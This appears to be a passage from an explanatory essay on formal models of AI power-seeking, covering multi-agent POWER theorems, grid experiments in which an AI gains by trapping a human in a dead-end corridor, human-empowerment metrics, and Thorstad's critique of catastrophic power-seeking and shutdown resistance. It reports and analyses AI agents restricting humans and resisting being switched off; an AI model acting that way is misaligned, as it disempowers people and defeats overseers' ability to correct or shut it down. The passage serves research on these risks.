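The constant-sum condition is also more restrictive than it looks, because Stavrianos states it for every combination of types. If we change one player's type but keep the other types and all actions fixed, the other players' rewards stay the same, so this player's reward must also stay the same to keep the sum constant. Taken literally, the condition therefore leaves each player with only one possible goal.

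The condition makes more sense if it applies only to combinations of types that can occur together, as in the game with Ann and Ben. The proof still works with this restriction, but in a two-player game each player's goal must be the exact opposite of the other's. The theorem shows that POWER is scarce between players with opposite goals who play well. It doesn't cover two agents with unrelated goals, which is the more relevant case for the instrumental convergence thesis.

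Players with identical rewards are at the other extreme. Their goals don't conflict, but they still need to coordinate, so their POWER doesn't always add up to its best possible total, although Stavrianos suspected that it does. Suppose two partners each get 1 if both choose plan A, ½ if both choose plan B, and 0 if they choose different plans. If both choose B, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has POWER ½, although each could have POWER 1 if the other chose A.

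A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats opposed and shared goals as limiting cases and hypothesises a more general relationship between how well agents' goals agree and how scarce POWER is.

### A human and a fast-learning AI on a grid

Harris and simonsdsuo (a username) examined goals between these extremes by computing POWER for two agents on small grids. They described this work in *Instrumental convergence* (2022), part of a series of forum posts.

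With one agent, the experimenters estimated POWER from many reward functions, with each state's reward drawn independently from a uniform distribution. On a 3×3 grid where the agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put, the centre has the most POWER and the corners the least. In a maze of 31 cells, an agent with γ = 0.01 has the most POWER at junctions anywhere in the maze and the least at dead ends. At γ = 0.99, POWER is highest in a few cells near the middle of the maze.

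POWER is higher in the middle of the maze, but the differences between neighbouring cells are small. An agent alone in the maze can undo every move, so by the earlier bound on reversible moves, neighbouring cells differ in POWER by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A heat map coloured from the lowest value to the highest makes these differences look large.

With two agents, each one's best policy depends on the other's, and there can be several equilibria with different values. Harris and his co-author avoid this problem by letting the agents learn one after the other:

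1. The human, Agent H, learns an optimal policy for each of its reward functions while the AI, Agent A, moves at random. This represents a world in which nobody has built the AI yet.
2. The experimenters freeze the human's policies.
3. The AI learns an optimal policy for each combination of a frozen human policy and a reward function of its own.

This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their policies barely change while it learns. The POWER formula stays the same, except that a state now consists of both agents' positions and the human's value is calculated differently. It is the value of the human's frozen policy when the AI follows its learned policy. The AI's value is still an optimal value, because the AI has adapted to the human's policy.

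The human's POWER here is therefore closer to POWER for bounded agents than to Stavrianos's measure. Stavrianos measures what a player could get with the best reply to the others' strategies, while this measure is what the human gets with policies learned before the AI arrived. A low value may mean that the human has few options, or that the human's policies use the available options badly now that the AI is present.

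### How the correlation of POWER depends on the correlation of rewards

On the 3×3 grid, the two agents have 81 joint positions. When their reward functions are always identical, they have the same POWER at every joint position, so the correlation across positions is 1. The human has slightly more POWER when it is in a corner and the AI is in the centre (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI makes better use of the centre for their shared goal.

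When the reward functions are independent, the correlation between the agents' POWER is about −0.5. Positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, even though their goals are unrelated. Harris calls this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

The experimenters also mixed the two cases, giving the agents identical rewards with probability β and independent rewards otherwise, which makes β the correlation between their rewards. The correlation between the agents' POWER rises with β and reaches zero at about β = 0.2. This threshold comes from one small grid and one way of mixing. Correlation is a crude measure of agreement, since two reward functions can be highly correlated overall even if the AI's favourite state is terrible for the human.

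The agents in these experiments can pass through each other, but they still conflict because the experimenters define goals by giving every joint position its own random reward. As Harris notes in a footnote, the human faces a completely new set of rewards each time the AI moves.

A single step with γ near 0 shows the effect. Suppose the human can choose between two cells. If the AI has only one option, the human gets the better of two uniform rewards, so the human's POWER is 2/3. If the AI has two options and independent goals, the human can't predict its choice and can only pick the cell with the better average reward. This lowers the human's POWER to 37/60 (about 0.62). The second option raises the AI's POWER from 1/2 to 2/3, however many options the human has. Harris and his co-author found the same pattern on the grids. The human did worse when the AI had more options, while the human's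 position made little difference to the AI.

If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, the human in this example would have POWER 2/3 in both cases, and on the grids the correlation between the agents' POWER across all joint positions would be exactly zero. Without physical contact, the competition therefore depends on the assumption that each agent's reward also depends on the other's position. That assumption is reasonable if the agents are changing a world they share, but it doesn't follow from their having independent goals.

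### Blocking a corridor

In the maze, Harris and simonsdsuo repeated the experiment with independent goals and then added a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell. These are the correlations between their POWER:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The physical-contact rule reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Without the rule, the human in one example had more POWER when the AI was in the next corridor cell (0.680) than when it was at a junction (0.653), where the AI had more options. With the rule, these values were 0.640 and 0.651, because an adjacent AI blocked the human's way. Being adjacent was also bad for the AI, so both agents had a reason to keep their distance.

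For farsighted agents, the rule made the conflict worse. The AI had the most POWER in positions from which it could trap the human in the dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right corner, and the human's POWER was unusually low in those same positions. Signs of this pattern appeared rather suddenly as γ rose above 0.9.

This fits the theory for a single agent, because the bound on reversible moves no longer applies once another agent can close the exit. The AI probably gains from trapping the human because both agents' rewards depend on their joint position, and a trapped human has less influence over it.

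The trap is the clearest case in these experiments of one agent gaining POWER by restricting another whose goals are not opposed to its own. But the experimenters report how much POWER each position gives, not how often the AI's best policy leads it to set the trap. As the Fork environment showed, a position can have more POWER without most optimal policies leading to it.

The correlation also weights every joint position equally, including positions the agents would rarely reach, and it doesn't measure how much POWER the human loses. In the example without physical contact, moving the AI from the corridor to the junction lowers the human's POWER by only 0.027.

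Harris describes the results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, selected for the posts from hundreds of experiments. In early tests, the trained AI could more easily exploit a human that had learned alongside an AI with a fixed, predictable routine than a human that had learned alongside one that moved at random.

### Measuring human power directly

A different approach is to measure the power people have and make preserving it the AI's aim. Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed such a measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, calling it "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" (ICCEA) power. It estimates how many goals a person could freely choose to reach, given what they know, how well they can plan and what others do.

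A goal is a set of states in which something the person might want is true. For each possible goal, the AI system (the "robot") estimates the probability that the person would attain it. The person's power, in bits, is

log₂ of the sum over goals of (probability of attaining the goal)^ζ

A person who is certain to attain whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of power. Heitzig and Potham set the exponent ζ above 1 so that the measure rewards reliability.

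The exponent makes the measure differ from POWER even in a simple case. Suppose there are four possible final states. In the first situation, a person can reach either of two of them with certainty. In the second, the person can choose between two coin flips, one between two of the states and the other between the remaining two. If one of the four states, chosen at random, has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, a very farsighted optimal agent has POWER 1/2 in both situations. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, the person has 1 bit of power in the first situation and 0 bits in the second.

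The robot models a person's behaviour as a mixture of habit and imperfect planning, rather than assuming that people act optimally. In the 2025 version, it also assumes that the person plans for the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. The robot can therefore increase the person's power by making commitments, such as labelling its buttons correctly, without having to guess the person's goal.

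In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive most of the formula from axioms. Under one axiom, adding a goal the person can't reach leaves their power unchanged. Under another, the person's power in two independent situations combined is the sum of their power in each. The formula now uses a discounted probability of reaching each goal, so goals that take longer to reach count for less. Under suitable assumptions, including a fully rational person, the measure is at least as large as the corresponding version of empowerment.

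They also aggregate power across people:

aggregate power = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξ · individual power)

With ξ = 1, the 2025 paper's example value, two people with 2 bits each have an aggregate power of 1. If one person has 4 bits and the other has 0, the aggregate is about −0.09. Giving the first person more power can't raise the aggregate to 0 while the second has none. The formula thus gives the robot little reason to concentrate power among a few people.

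These are the main differences from POWER:

| | POWER | Human power |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Reward functions from a chosen distribution | Sets of states from a chosen collection |
| Behaviour | Optimal for each goal | What a model of the person predicts |
| Other agents | Part of the environment | People and a robot whose policies affect what each person can attain |
| Combining goals | Average of the values | Logarithm of a sum that favours reliable goals |
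| Purpose | Explaining and predicting what agents do | Giving a robot something to increase |

Someone still has to choose which sets of states count as goals, just as someone has to choose the reward distribution for POWER. The measure also depends on the robot's model of human behaviour, and a wrong model could lead the robot to count options that people can't use.

Heitzig and Potham use stylised situations to argue that a robot with this objective would follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They also expect it to protect itself from harm, because a working robot can help people attain their goals. Self-preservation is therefore an instrumental goal even for a robot whose only aim is to empower people, though that aim limits what the robot should do to survive.

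### How far the power-seeking would go

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad names the two claims that Gallow also separates. Goal Realization is the claim that things such as power would help achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such things. Thorstad adds a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

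Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people seek some money or influence. Far fewer seek great power at serious cost to others, and hardly anyone tries to control the world. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an agent would try to control the world. It therefore has to show that the agent would care very little about what happens to people, or that its other goals would outweigh this concern.

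Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting". He says their theorems support a different claim, that an agent already pursuing goals that would disempower humanity would probably resist being switched off. This claim answers someone who thinks we could simply turn such an agent off, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to have such goals.

One of the two ways he considers to close the gap is to argue that agents keep their options open and that this requires taking resources from people. He replies, citing Gallow, that disempowering people might remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Even if it did preserve options, the agent might not value them enough to cause a catastrophe.

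The other way is to argue that POWER-seeking is itself the dangerous kind of power-seeking. But POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could seek it to "benefit humanity, drink green tea, or save the whales".

The theorem on average reward supports a broader shutdown claim than the one Thorstad states. The theorem covers most reward functions, not just those of agents already set on disempowering people, so it gives some reason to expect conflict over the off switch even when an agent's final goal isn't hostile. But Thorstad is right about the degree, because avoiding shutdown doesn't require controlling anything beyond what could cause the shutdown, and the theorem doesn't measure what other people lose.

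The multi-agent results provide such a measure, though each covers only part of the gap. Stavrianos's theorem shows that POWER is scarce at equilibrium if the players' goals are opposed. In Thorstad's argument, however, a conflict between an agent's goals and ours has to be shown rather than assumed.

The maze experiments don't assume opposed goals, and the blocked corridor shows that an agent can benefit from restricting a person even when their goals are unrelated. This supports a form of Goal Realization in which one agent gains by limiting another, but it doesn't establish Goal Pursuit, let alone the catastrophic version. The maze also leaves out the possibility Thorstad takes from Gallow, because the human in it has nothing to teach or trade. On the 3×3 grid, a modest overlap in goals removed the negative correlation, which fits Thorstad's point that an agent's concern for others matters.

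Tarsney's result about near-absolute power comes closer to the question of degree, since it gives conditions under which an agent would take a large risk to gain control over every outcome. But his decision trees have only one agent and don't measure what anyone else loses.

To support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, an experimenter would have to count the goals for which an agent's best policy leaves people with almost no POWER. Harris's method already produces a best policy for each pair of reward functions, so the experimenter could do this in the maze. It would be harder to build an environment in which disempowering people has realistic drawbacks for the agent and the agent can achieve many of its goals without doing so.
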